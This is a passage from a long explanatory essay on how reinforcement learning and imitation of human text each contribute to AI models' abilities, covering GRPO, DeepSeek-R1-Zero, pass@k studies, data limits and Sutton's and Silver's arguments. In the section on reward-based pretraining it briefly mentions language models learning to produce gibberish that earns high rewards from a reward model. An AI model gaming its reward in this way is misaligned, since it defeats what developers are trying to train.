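A successor, Dreamer 4, used both imitation and RL. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, trained it on 2,541 hours of the paid players' recordings, and it never played the game during training. It first learned to predict the video, then learned to imitate the players' actions, and was finally trained by RL inside its own world model. In 1,000 hour-long test games with mouse and keyboard controls, it made an iron pickaxe in 29 per cent and obtained a diamond in 0.7 per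 cent.

An imitator built on Google's Gemma 3, a model pretrained on text and images, made an iron pickaxe in 11 per cent of games. Dreamer 4 did better than this imitator even before Dreamer 4's RL stage, so predicting Minecraft video was better preparation for playing the game than much broader pretraining. RL in imagination then improved Dreamer 4 further, most of all on the hardest items.

### Why a few bits can be enough

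RL often produces large gains in a language model within a few hundred or a few thousand updates, and sometimes visible ones within ten, even though it should barely affect the model if only information per unit of computation mattered. If each update uses 1,000 attempts, ten updates provide at most 10,000 bits, which is what pretraining gets from about 3,300 tokens. Pretraining on a few extra pages of text would be unlikely to improve a model noticeably.

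The likely explanation is that a token and a reward give information about different things. In a worked solution to an algebra problem, log loss gives as much weight to whether the writer chose "hence" or "so" as to an equally surprising choice between a plus and a minus sign. Most of the information in pretraining is therefore about details that don't affect whether the answer is right. A reward for the right answer doesn't depend on the wording, so although it provides very little information, all of it is about the goal.

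A pretrained model also has much less left to learn. It can already read the problem, do the algebra and attempt several methods. If it can approach a type of problem in 1,000 ways, identifying the best one takes only about 10 bits. Learning English from rewards would take far more. Developers therefore often train the model on text that resembles the intended tasks before they start RL. This extra training raises the success rate, which makes attempts informative, and leaves less to learn from rewards.

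However, a loss on every token doesn't guarantee new information on every token. When a model trains by imitation on its own correct answers, the only new information is which answers were kept, because the model wrote the text. RL often works better than this kind of training, but that is weak evidence that irrelevant bits in the text made the useful ones harder to learn. A simpler explanation is that RL usually learns from failed attempts as well.

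### How well the explanation fits

This account explains why RL failed from scratch in OpenAI's Minecraft experiment and succeeded after imitation. But imitation both made rewards more frequent and taught the agent skills it would otherwise have had to learn through RL, and the experiment can't show which mattered more.

OpenAI's Dota system learned from frequent rewards, without human examples, and became superhuman, but only after about 45,000 years of game time. Frequent rewards can make it possible to learn from scratch, but the network still has to learn a great deal from them.

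The explanation is hard to test because, although tokens and rewards are easy to count, researchers have no accepted method for calculating in advance how many bits a pretrained model needs to become good at programming. A supporter can say that the model needed only a few bits if RL succeeds, or too many if it fails. The success rate is more useful because developers can measure it before training and predict that RL will stall where it is close to zero.

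Ord's argument leads him to expect RL to make models much better at the tasks developers reward, but to bring fewer of the unplanned abilities that appeared in GPT-3 and GPT-4. Pretraining covered thousands of subjects that nobody had chosen to test, whereas DeepMind's early Atari agents usually got worse at learning one game after training on another. This prediction is easier to check than the argument itself, because if Ord is right, scores on rewarded tasks will rise faster than scores on tasks that no developer thought to include.

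## What reinforcement learning adds to a model trained on human text

Since 2024, developers have used RL to make language models much better at mathematics, programming and long tasks. Whether the size of these gains vindicates researchers who held the RL-first view in 2016 depends on what RL adds to models trained by imitation. The RL-first view has a much better case if RL creates abilities that the text didn't supply. If RL mostly makes a model more reliable at things it learned from text, imitation is still the main route to general intelligence.

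### One RLVR update, step by step

Many developers use an algorithm from DeepSeek called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company's report on its reasoning models, an update works like this:

1. The model writes a group of answers to the same question. DeepSeek used groups of 16.
2. A program gives each answer a reward, r, which is 1 if the final result is right and 0 if it is wrong. DeepSeek added a smaller task, a reward for putting the reasoning and the answer in the correct format.
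3. The program compares each reward with the others in the group: A = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation.
4. Training makes answers with a positive A more likely and answers with a negative A less likely, in proportion to A.

A is the advantage, and every token in an answer gets the same one. Its size depends on how many of the 16 answers are right (leaving out the format reward):

| Right answers out of 16 | A for a right answer | A for a wrong answer |
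|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 3.87 | −0.26 |
| 4 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 8 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 15 | 0.26 | −3.87 |
| 16 | 0 | – |

A single success among 15 failures has a large effect on the model, but the model learns nothing from a group with no successes. If it has a 1 per cent chance of answering a question correctly, only about 15 per cent of groups of 16 attempts will contain a right answer.

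The group mean replaces the value network, which older algorithms train alongside the policy to predict the final reward. DeepSeek argues that making this prediction from a partial answer is almost impossible when answers are long, because the model may later abandon what it has written so far.

GRPO also limits how much the model can change. Once a good answer has become 1 + ε times as likely as it was when the model generated it, the update stops raising its probability. A second term penalises the model for drifting from a reference model. DeepSeek made this penalty small and replaced the reference with the latest model every 400 updates, so over a long run the model could end up far from where it started.

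### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

DeepSeek made R1-Zero by applying this procedure directly to a base model trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. It skipped supervised fine-tuning because its researchers suspected that human ways of reasoning would limit what the model tried. They also thought that written solutions often leave out the checking and reconsidering that led to them. The only instruction in the prompt was to reason before answering.

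Over 10,400 updates, the model's average score on the 2024 AIME mathematics contest rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. Taking the most common of several answers to each problem raised the score to 86.7 per cent, far above that of the average human competitor. The model's answers grew longer, and it began to check its work and try alternative methods. At one point it suddenly began writing "wait" much more often when it went back over a step. Nobody had given it examples of this behaviour after pretraining.

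DeepSeek then built R1, which added fine-tuning on examples and rewards based on human preferences:

| Test | R1-Zero | R1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 77.9% | 79.8% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 75.8% | 71.5% |
| IF-Eval (following instructions) | 46.6% | 83.3% |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (win rate on general requests) | 24.7% | 87.6% |

The extra stages made the model far more useful as an assistant but hardly changed its mathematics score. R1-Zero is therefore good evidence that RL can produce strong reasoning without human demonstrations of how to reason at length, which is roughly what RL-first researchers had expected.

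R1-Zero's result is much weaker evidence for RL from scratch, because the base model could already solve some of the problems. If a model has a 15.6 per cent chance of success on a question, 93 per cent of groups of 16 attempts will include at least one correct answer, so R1-Zero had plenty of successes to learn from. DeepSeek says that the pretraining data contained a lot of mathematics and code, and that this allowed the base model to produce plausible solutions for RL to select from. Some of the web pages in that data also contained answers written by OpenAI's models.

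RL was also a small part of the training. R1-Zero generated about 5.3 million answers, at 512 per update. The maximum answer length was 32,768 tokens at first and 65,536 later, so the answers contained at most about 211 billion tokens, or 1.4 per cent of the number used in pretraining. RL's share of the computation was higher than its share of the tokens, because generating a token and then training on it takes more computation than processing one in pretraining, but pretraining still used most of the computation.

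### Whether RL creates abilities or selects them

A model that solves a problem once in a hundred attempts will usually fail it on an ordinary test, but it has some ability that RL could make more reliable. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, looked for such ability with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its pass@k on that problem is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

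Suppose a test has two problems. A base model solves the first 30 per cent of the time and the second 2 per cent. After RL, it solves the first 90 per cent of the time and never solves the second. Its average score on a single attempt rises from 16 to 45 per cent. But if each problem gets 128 attempts and one success is enough, the base model scores 96 per cent and the RL-trained model only 50 per cent.

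Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and questions about images. RL-trained models solved more problems when given one attempt at each, but their base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds. On the Minerva mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 percentage points ahead at 128 attempts. The base models also assigned fairly high probabilities to the RL-trained models' solutions. Yue and colleagues concluded that current RLVR makes models better at finding solutions they could already produce, but narrows the range of problems they can solve. Training a model on a stronger model's solutions did widen that range.

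Lucky guesses could explain part of the result. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so someone who guessed at random 1,024 times would have a 64 per cent chance of getting the right answer at least once. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to problems that the models rarely solved. On a set of school problems, the base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25, and the RL-trained model for 23 of 25. On the AIME, the figures were five of six and four of six. These samples are small, but they suggest that most of the base models' successes were not lucky guesses. Programming tests are even harder to pass by guessing.

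Liu and colleagues at Nvidia concluded the opposite in 2025, that reinforcement learning (RL) can discover solutions absent from the original model. Using a method they called ProRL (prolonged RL), they trained a small model for much longer than usual and on a wider range of tasks. They reported that on some tasks the starting model never succeeded, however many times they sampled it, while the RL-trained model succeeded every time.

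But a model can fail every attempt for reasons other than a lack of ability. *Scaling Up RL* (2025), a later report on the same model, notes that the starting model did badly even on simple algebra and arithmetic, and often got the format wrong. RL fixed this easily, but the model often made no meaningful progress on several harder kinds of task, including some puzzles and games. The starting model had also learned by imitating DeepSeek-R1, so it was not strictly a base model.

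Long tasks cause a further problem for both sides. Suppose a solution takes 20 steps, and RL changes only the probability of getting each step right:

| Chance of each step | Chance of all 20 steps | Chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 in 10^20 | Almost 0 |
| 50% | 1 in a million | 0.1% |
| 70% | 0.08% | 55% |
| 95% | 36% | Almost 100% |

If RL raises the chance of getting each step right from 10 to 95 per cent, the solution to a task with many steps will seem new, because no feasible test would find it in the base model. But the base model could already get each step right one time in ten. On a one-step task, the same training would seem only to select an ability the base model already had, since ten attempts would usually reveal it. The same kind of learning, applied to tasks of different lengths, could therefore explain both Yue and colleagues' findings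 and the ProRL results.

This makes the distinction between creating and selecting less clear than it sounds. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that if k is astronomically large, even random tokens would eventually form the right solution. By that standard, AlphaGo Zero also only selected, because a network with random weights gives every legal move some probability, yet nobody would say that the untrained network could already play Go. It is more useful to ask how often a model succeeds within a practical number of attempts, and for long tasks RL can raise that rate from zero. Users also seldom have a program that can pick the one correct answer out of a thousand.

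### Why RL may neglect hard problems

The narrowing that Yue and colleagues found may come partly from the goal developers give RL. Standard RL maximises the average chance of success, so raising the chance on one problem from 0.1 to 1.1 per cent counts as much as raising it on another from 50 to 51 per cent. If the second gain is easier to achieve, training will favour it.

Tajwar, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, compare this with maximising the logarithm of the chance of success, as log loss does in supervised learning. On the logarithmic scale, the first improvement is worth 2.40 and the second only 0.02. They show the connection with this identity:

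log p = −[(1 − p) + (1 − p)²/2 + (1 − p)³/3 + ...]

Each (1 − p)^k is the chance that k attempts all fail. Standard RL keeps only the first term, where k = 1. The later terms matter most when success is rare. Tajwar and colleagues approximate the full sum with a small change to the algorithm. They divide the summed updates from successful attempts by the number of successes instead of the number of attempts.

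They tested the idea on image classification, where ordinary supervised training provides a direct comparison. Standard RL made almost no progress from a random start, even with 1,024 guesses per image. With the same number of guesses, their method nearly matched supervised training. In reasoning tests with a perfect checker, it made repeated sampling up to 20 times as efficient as GRPO did. Some of the loss of range therefore probably comes from flaws in current algorithms that better ones can fix. Researchers were still arguing over Yue and colleagues' conclusion in June 2026, when *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* appeared.

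### When practice works better than examples

RL may also help a model apply what it has learned under new conditions. *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a card game and a navigation task. In the card game, the model had to combine four numbers to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In the navigation task, the model was trained on compass directions such as "northeast" and tested on directions such as "slightly left".

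The researchers started from the same 11-billion-parameter model and gave it further training by either SFT or RL. These are its scores under the new rules when it received the tasks as text or as images:

| Task | Starting model | After more SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Cards, images | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Navigation, text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
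| Navigation, images | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |

SFT made the model worse in every case, while RL improved it. The fall from 80.8 to 1.3 per cent probably happened because the model had learned to answer with compass directions whatever the prompt asked for. It can't mean that the model forgot how to find its way. RL also had an advantage, because a checker gave the model feedback and let it revise its answer. RL worked only after some SFT, because the model's output format was too unstable without it.

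The paper's title also claims more than its evidence supports. The SFT data covered one narrow task with one set of rules, while pretraining covers many tasks and many ways of describing them. GPT-3 learned only by imitation, yet it could follow instructions and examples it had never seen. Better examples can also improve SFT. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) reports earlier findings that small models fine-tuned on a stronger model's answers could match or beat RL at reasoning.

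That method needs a stronger model to copy. In *Llama-Nemotron* (2025), Nvidia reports that SFT on a strong teacher's solutions was very effective for smaller models, but that surpassing the teacher required large-scale RLVR. This is the clearest support in recent practice for Silver and colleagues' claim that imitation alone has a ceiling. It is also consistent with the chess experiments, where a model trained on Stockfish's evaluations remained weaker than Stockfish.

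### Why RL can help without new information

*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* examines a puzzle about RLHF. Training a reward model on people's choices and then using it to train the language model adds no information about what people prefer, and can lose some. Fitting the language model directly to the choices would seem simpler and at least as good.

The paper proves that the two approaches should give the same result under ideal conditions, which include perfect training and a reward model that can express exactly the same preferences as the language model. In practice, the results differed when the researchers trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model to summarise posts and used GPT-4o to compare its summaries with ones written by people. The model won 49.7 per cent of comparisons after direct fitting, and 56.1 per cent after training on its own summaries, ranked by a reward model. Both versions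 used the same human choices, loss function and number of updates. A second round of direct fitting raised the win rate from 49.7 to only 52.2 per cent.

The explanation that held up best in the paper's tests is that judging is often easier than doing, just as checking a completed sudoku is easier than solving one. A fairly simple reward model can therefore learn to recognise a good summary from limited data, and RL then has to search only the ways of writing that score well with such a model. Direct fitting has to search all the ways of writing that agree with the data, including many complicated ones that work badly on new posts.

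The same reasoning may apply to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), where checking an answer is usually far easier than producing it. But the experiment covered only preferences, and the rewards in RLVR also add new information, because the checker has the correct answer or runs the code.

The paper casts doubt on a more familiar explanation, the idea behind DAgger that practice lets a learner see its own mistakes and recover from them. A language model can't delete a token it has written, but it can still write "wait" and correct itself, as R1-Zero learned to do. The explanation may therefore fit long reasoning better than summaries.

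### The case that imitation still does most of the work

Some AI safety researchers accept that RL matters a great deal in practice but argue that even the language models of 2026 got most of their knowledge and skills from imitation.

The argument relies partly on how little information a reward carries. Even if RL used half of a model's training computation, it might provide only about 0.01 per cent of the information. For example, suppose the right answer to a question is 20 tokens long. A network with random weights and a vocabulary of 131,072 tokens would produce it with a probability of 1 in 2^340. If pretraining raises that to 1 in 1,000 and RL then raises it to 90 per cent, pretraining has doubled the probability about 330 times and RL about 10 times.

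Models' written reasoning also suggests that RL has not transformed them. RLVR rewards the final answer, so the reward itself does not keep the reasoning readable. If RL had transformed these models, their reasoning might by now look like random tokens. It is sometimes odd, but people can mostly follow it, presumably because the models learned to reason from human text. Laboratories also still pay experts to write examples for models to imitate, which they would have little reason to do if RL had made examples unimportant.

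Critics reply that a small amount of information can be decisive, because RL may change a model's goals and general habits of reasoning, which take little information to describe but affect everything the model does. Measuring improvement by doublings of the chance of success also puts most weight on changes that nobody would notice. A model with a 1 in 2^300 chance of success is no more useful than one with a 1 in 2^340 chance, whereas raising the chance from 1 in 1,000 to 90 per cent makes a model dependable enough to use.

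Another reply is that companies appear to spend heavily on RL. Outsiders guess that it takes anywhere from about 20 per cent to more than half of training computation. A company should move computation to whichever stage brings more benefit, so a large RL budget suggests that the last dollar spent on RL is worth about as much as the last dollar spent on pretraining. This is a good reason to think RL matters, but it doesn't show how much each stage contributes in total. Pretraining has diminishing returns, so it can supply most of a model's abilities even if spending more on it would bring little benefit.

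Reasoning may be readable partly because developers reward it for being so, which weakens the argument from readable reasoning. R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese within a single answer, so when DeepSeek trained R1, it added a reward for the proportion of words in the right language, even though this slightly lowered performance. A model could also learn new ways of solving problems and still describe them in ordinary words, as mathematicians do.

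In a few days, AlphaGo Zero built up knowledge of Go that had taken people centuries, and went beyond it. No published result shows RL doing anything similar for a language model in a field where it had little human work to imitate. RL on language models has worked best in mathematics and programming, where human text is abundant and a program can check the model's answers. It is unclear whether checkable answers would be enough without that text.

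### The proposal to begin with reward

In *General Intelligence Requires Reward-based Pretraining* (2025), Han, Pari and colleagues argue that RL comes too late in current training. They think next-token prediction leaves models in a local minimum, a state that small changes can't improve even though much better states exist. Most text gives the results of thinking without the thinking. A model that reads "3 × 4 = 12" may memorise the answer, whereas one rewarded for multiplying correctly might learn a procedure that works for any numbers.

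In the first test, researchers asked models to program in unfamiliar languages. The prompt explained each language's rules and included examples. In a language with only eight commands, most models wrote correct programs for printing a two-letter word no more than 13 per cent of the time, even after ten examples. OpenAI's o1, which had trained extensively with RL, succeeded 65 per cent of the time. But o1 almost never wrote a correct program to sort five items, and it had no clear advantage in Befunge, whose programs run in any direction across a grid. These models date from 2024, so their scores are weak evidence about current models. OpenAI trained o1 with RL after pretraining, so the result also supports using RL at that stage.

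Han and colleagues next compared the two approaches in Go on a small 9-by-9 board. One program learned by RL from scratch, while others first imitated games by the top 100 human players. The program trained from scratch won every game against the program that only imitated. RL improved the imitators, but the researchers penalised them for moving away from human play. The program trained from scratch won 66 per cent of its games against an imitator with a mild penalty and 92 per cent against one with a stronger penalty.

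This is a cleaner comparison than DeepMind's matches between different versions of AlphaGo, but it mainly shows how much the penalty hurts performance. Han and colleagues agree that without the penalty, and with unlimited training, both approaches could reach the same level, but they argue that language models need it because otherwise they learn to produce gibberish that earns high rewards. This is a real risk when a reward model gives the score. R1-Zero, however, used an automatic checker and only a very small penalty relative to a reference that kept changing, and it became much better at mathematics without turning to gibberish. The penalty may therefore be less of an obstacle than the Go experiment suggests.

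Their last experiment used a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, which had to say which of several vectors was at right angles to a given one:

| Training | Score on training questions | Score on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 88% | 89% |
| SFT, then RL | 100% | 80% |
| RL only | 94% | 93% |

The model trained on example answers learned to answer without first working through the problem, and RL didn't change that. This is a reason to be wary of examples that omit the reasoning, and DeepSeek had a similar concern when it skipped SFT for R1-Zero. But all three versions began with ordinary pretraining, so the experiment can't show that pretraining itself is harmful.

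Han and colleagues used a pretrained model because a language model with random weights would almost never earn a reward. To avoid this problem, they propose training a network first on artificial games and puzzles that use far fewer symbols than language does. Once the network had learned to reason, researchers would keep its middle layers and retrain the outer ones on language. They find it encouraging that training on computer code before natural language seems to help models reason, and that a transformer with random middle layers can learn simple algorithms when only its outermost layers are trained.

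The proposal is coherent, but nobody has yet shown that reasoning learned from such puzzles would transfer to language well enough to replace pretraining on text. The model would also need a source of knowledge about the world. Han and colleagues would store this knowledge in a separate memory that the reasoning network could access, so it would still come from human text.

### Why outsiders can't divide the credit

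In METR's tests, the strongest models of 2026 completed work that takes skilled people many hours, something no base model has been shown to do. Language models have also produced new results in research mathematics, including work on the unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among a set of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. RL almost certainly contributed to both, but nobody outside the AI laboratories can say how much.

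To measure what reinforcement learning adds, researchers would need the base model, copies saved after each later stage, and the amount of computation each stage used. OpenAI published such a comparison for GPT-4 in 2023, when the later stage was RLHF. Companies now usually keep their best base models private, and most figures for RL computation are guesses. For some of the mathematical results, the companies haven't released the model's reasoning either, so mathematicians can't see how it reached the answer.

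The imitation and reinforcement learning stages have also become hard to separate, because base models now learn partly from text written by RL-trained models, and developers often train a model to imitate its own successful attempts. Either practice could reasonably be classified as both imitation and reinforcement learning.

Even complete records wouldn't show how much of a model's ability came from RL, because each stage depends on the other. In OpenAI's Minecraft experiment, only the combination of imitation and RL produced diamonds in a substantial share of games, so the diamonds can't be divided into a share from imitation and a share from RL. The evidence does show that RL can take a language model beyond the examples it learned from, as RL-first researchers expected. It gives much less support to their claim that reward had to be the main route from the beginning, because every language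 model that has benefited from RL in this way had first learned from an enormous amount of human text.

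## The remaining case against imitation: finite data, new knowledge and continual learning

David Silver and Richard Sutton don't dispute that predicting human text has produced impressive systems, but they argue that this approach has limits that more computation won't remove. Human text is finite, it records only what people already know or believe, and models trained on it normally stop learning once people start using them.

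### The supply of human text

In his 2025 interview with Patel, Sutton said that language models can benefit from more computation only "up to the limits of the Internet". In *Will we run out of data?* (2024), Villalobos, Ho and colleagues had estimated the stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90 per cent range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The estimate adjusts for quality and for how many times a model can usefully train on the same text. If datasets kept growing as they had, developers would be training on that much text between 2026 and 2032.

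The base model for DeepSeek-R1, from late 2024, was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, about a twentieth of the central estimate. If datasets grew 2.5-fold a year from there, they would reach 300 trillion tokens in about 2028. Most leading companies no longer publish the size of their datasets, so outsiders can't tell how close they are to that figure.

The corrected Chinchilla formula suggests that reaching the limit would matter less than it sounds. Finite data adds 0.032 to the loss per token with 14 trillion tokens and would add 0.011 with 300 trillion, so twenty times as much text would lower the loss by only 0.021. An infinite supply could lower it by only another 0.011. This extrapolates the formula to 600 times the largest dataset used to fit it, and small reductions in loss can still bring valuable abilities. But developers will probably get poor returns from human text well before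 they run out of it.

They can also learn more from the text they have. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), Kim, Kotha and colleagues asked how much a model could learn from a fixed dataset if computation were unlimited. They matched their baseline with about a fifth of the data by combining several networks and penalising large weights much more heavily than usual. Their main tests used only 200 million tokens, so the saving may be smaller at the scale of a commercial model.

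The other reply is synthetic data, or text written by models. A model gains nothing, on average, from imitating its own unfiltered text. Imitation changes the weights along ∇ log π(x) for each text x, and if the model wrote the texts, the average change is:

Σ π(x) × ∇ log π(x) = Σ ∇π(x) = ∇ Σ π(x) = ∇ 1 = 0

The last step holds because the probabilities always add up to 1. Random sampling makes the problem worse, because a phrase that the model uses once in 1,000 texts has a 37 per cent chance of being absent from a sample of 1,000, and a model retrained only on that sample will tend to lose it. Researchers call the result of many such rounds model collapse. Keeping the original human text in the training data counteracts it.

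Useful synthetic data needs information from outside the model that generates it. A program that discards wrong answers provides some of this information, which is why training on filtered solutions works. Existing documents can also provide it. For Kimi K2 (2025), the Chinese company Moonshot AI had a model reword factual text. A network trained once on each of ten rewordings answered 28.9 per cent of a set of factual questions correctly, compared with 23.8 per cent for a network trained ten times on the original text. The rewordings helped the network learn the facts in the original text without adding any new ones.

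Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed call synthetic data "a big mistake" in the 2026 Sequoia Capital podcast *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. They rely on what they call the big world hypothesis, that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent's approximations of it need constant updating. This objection is weak for synthetic mathematics, where a checker can be exactly right, but much stronger for synthetic text about customers, diseases or machinery, because a model can't generate an observation that nobody has made.

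### A model in a flat-Earth world

Silver argues that human data limits language models through its content as well as its quantity. According to *The Shape of the Ask* (rustj, 2026), he repeated in an April 2026 interview with *Wired* that dependence on this data fundamentally limits the models. His example is a model trained in a society where everyone believes that the Earth is flat. The model would learn to reproduce that belief, and predicting the society's text more accurately would only make it do so more reliably.

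Silver and Sutton propose an alternative in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They want agents that learn from long streams of experience instead of short conversations, act on the world and observe the results, and receive rewards based on the consequences. For example, an agent giving health advice could learn from a user's heart rate and sleep instead of a rater's opinion of the advice. It would keep adapting for months or years, and plan with a world model, as The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup* describes. Silver and Sutton predict that this experience will eventually far exceed the human data used to train today's systems, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind veteran David Silver raises $1B seed round to build superintelligence*.

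The flat-Earth example is persuasive, but how persuasive depends on what the society has written down. Suppose that at noon the Sun is directly overhead in one town and 7.2 degrees from overhead in another, 800 kilometres to the north. On a round Earth with a distant Sun, this gives a circumference of 800 × 360/7.2 = 40,000 kilometres. A flat Earth with the Sun about 6,300 kilometres up would explain both observations equally well. A measurement from a third town, 5,000 kilometres north of the first, would distinguish the two, because the angle there should be 45 degrees on the round Earth and about 38 on the flat one.

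If travellers had recorded the angle in the third town, log loss would favour a network that worked out the right geometry. The network would probably still answer "flat" when asked about the Earth's shape. If nobody had been there, nothing in the text would distinguish the theories. RLHF wouldn't help, because raters who believed in a flat Earth would reward the wrong answer. A reward for predicting the angle correctly would help, but somebody or something would have to measure it there.

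This is a good argument for letting AI systems run experiments and rewarding them according to the results, but a weak one for leaving out human text. A language model that already knew geometry and could request a measurement would be much closer to the answer than a network with random weights. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* cites AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that learned from about 100,000 human-made formal proofs before RL generated 100 million more.

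### The mathematics OpenAI published in October 2026

Language models have their strongest claim to new knowledge in mathematics. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. The company had posed about 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. The manuscripts include a claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central open question about how hard certain problems are to solve approximately.

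The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that most results came from a single fixed procedure and used an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking computation. The exceptions included a result on where the Riemann zeta function can equal zero, and people also edited that manuscript.

OpenAI supplied versions of many of the proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check that a conclusion follows from the formal definitions and assumptions. Mathematicians still have to decide whether those definitions match the original problem and whether the result matters. Other manuscripts have no Lean version, and OpenAI says some of them could contain errors. The independent panel of mathematicians that advised on the release has not endorsed the findings.

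Some errors appeared within a day. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that OpenAI withdrew three papers on 7 October because of a sign error that invalidated an argument in one and affected the other two, and that it revised 14 more. These papers are a small part of the release, but they are little guide to the overall error rate, since experts need months or years to review major results. Some papers may also be hard to review. 24tv.ua's *OpenAI опубликовала 722 математические работы, но ученые уже обнаружили в них ошибки* (2026) relays a mathematician's account of a colleague who tried to read the paper on a problem he knew well and found it so unclear that he would have rejected it as a journal referee.

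In June 2026, Sutton argued that generative AI is good at imitation but can't make real discoveries because it can't evaluate its own outputs, as The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents* reports. If even a few dozen of OpenAI's results hold up under review, his claim doesn't hold for all systems built on language models. The withdrawn papers show that evaluation is still a weak point, but a system can use Lean to check its results wherever someone has formalised the problem.

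The results would not vindicate pure imitation either. Like OpenAI's earlier reasoning models, this one learned from both human text and RL, and nobody outside the company can tell how much each contributed. Human ideas may also have contributed more directly to one prominent result. Two mathematicians working on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid motion, accused OpenAI of using their data and ideas in the solution it announced in September. OpenAI denies this, according to 24tv.ua.

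Sutton had also made an exception for mathematics in 2025. When Patel pointed out that language models were winning gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad, Sutton replied that working out the consequences of assumptions is like ordinary planning, and that such a system does have the goal of finding a proof. In the empirical world, by contrast, an agent has to learn what its actions cause. OpenAI's papers therefore count against the idea that a model trained on human text can't go beyond it, but they don't address the flat-Earth problem, which can't be solved by proof without a measurement.

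### Sutton's argument that a text predictor has no goal

Sutton's deeper objection concerns continual learning, which means going on acquiring knowledge and skill in the weights during use. In the interview with Patel he argued roughly as follows:

1. An agent that learns during ordinary life needs something in ordinary life to tell it whether it acted well or predicted correctly.
2. In RL, reward shows whether an action was good, and the next observation shows whether a prediction about the world was right.
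3. A language model in use has neither. It writes something, and nothing in its setup defines what the right thing to write would have been.
4. Prior knowledge is an initial belief about some truth. Where there is no truth to check against, imitation can't supply prior knowledge.

Patel replied that a language model does have a goal, predicting the next token. Sutton rejected this because predicting tokens doesn't change the world. He also denied that the models predict what will happen to them, because the next token is the model's own action, and the model doesn't change if a user then responds unexpectedly.

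Sutton is right about how companies usually run these models, but the limitation isn't inherent in next-token prediction. Suppose a model suggests some code and the user replies "crashes". The model can assign a probability to that reply just as it does to its own words. If the probability was 0.05, the log loss is 3.00, and the developer could use that loss to update the weights. The user's reply is a consequence of the model's action, so it provides the ground truth Sutton asks for. Developers usually keep the weights fixed during use because frequent updates are expensive, can damage existing skills and are hard to test for safety.

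The fourth step fails in practice, because a network can acquire useful prior knowledge before its developer chooses a goal. DeepSeek's R1-Zero and OpenAI's Minecraft agent both learned by imitation first and were then trained with RL. The RL reward defined success, and what each network had already learned from people helped it succeed.

### Whether to begin with human knowledge

Patel accepted that future systems will need to learn from experience, and that most of the computation may eventually go into that learning. But his main point was that imitation would supply the starting point, because it lets a system get some answers right, and experience can then improve on them.

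Sutton conceded that this plan isn't bad in principle. He said that in every episode behind "The Bitter Lesson", researchers could have started with human knowledge and then added the methods that scale, but "in practice, it has always turned out to be bad". He suggested that people get locked into the approach based on human knowledge, though he said he was speculating.

The record is more mixed than "always" suggests. AlphaGo Zero's victory over AlphaGo Master supports Sutton, but AlphaStar did far worse when DeepMind removed the human games. Researchers could also become locked into using human data without this showing anything about the method itself. If they keep adding human data because it brings quick improvements, they may neglect better ways of learning from experience, even though those would still work on a pretrained network.

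Patel and Sutton also disagreed about how children learn. Patel thought that children learn partly by imitation, as when they copy their mothers' sounds. Sutton replied that infants wave their arms and move their eyes without any example of which muscles to use, and that animals learn by prediction and by trial and error. Sutton has identified a real difference between a child's imitation and behaviour cloning, which needs a record of the actions to be copied. A child who hears a word gets a target sound but no record of the movements that produced it.

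Patel then cited the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's work on skills such as hunting seals in the Arctic. Seal hunting has too many steps for one person to work out, so each generation has to copy its elders, perhaps with small improvements. Sutton agreed, but called this a small addition to the learning that people share with other animals. He thinks that if researchers understood a squirrel, they would be very close to understanding human intelligence.

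Which of them is right depends partly on what an AI system is for. A squirrel learns throughout its life and can cope with a forest it has never seen, but a language model with fixed weights can't adapt that well when it controls a robot. However, people want AI systems to write software and study diseases, which squirrels can't do. Those abilities depend on knowledge that people accumulated over many generations, largely by copying one another.

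In Sutton's vision, agents can also inherit knowledge. He suggested that once one digital agent had learned about the world, developers could copy it as the starting point for the next. He thought this would save far more effort than learning from people. Copying would save that effort, but only after someone had trained the first agent, and pretraining on human text is a way to avoid that initial work.

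### Byrnes's argument about fixed weights

Sutton asks what a language model could learn from during use. Byrnes (2026), in *You can’t imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, asks whether a model could acquire the ability to go on learning by imitating someone who does. His main example is DeepMind's deep Q-network, a program from 2013 that learned Atari games from reward. Suppose a transformer watches it improve from random play to expertise over a million steps, and learns to predict each of its moves. Byrnes argues that the transformer still couldn't take over as the learner:

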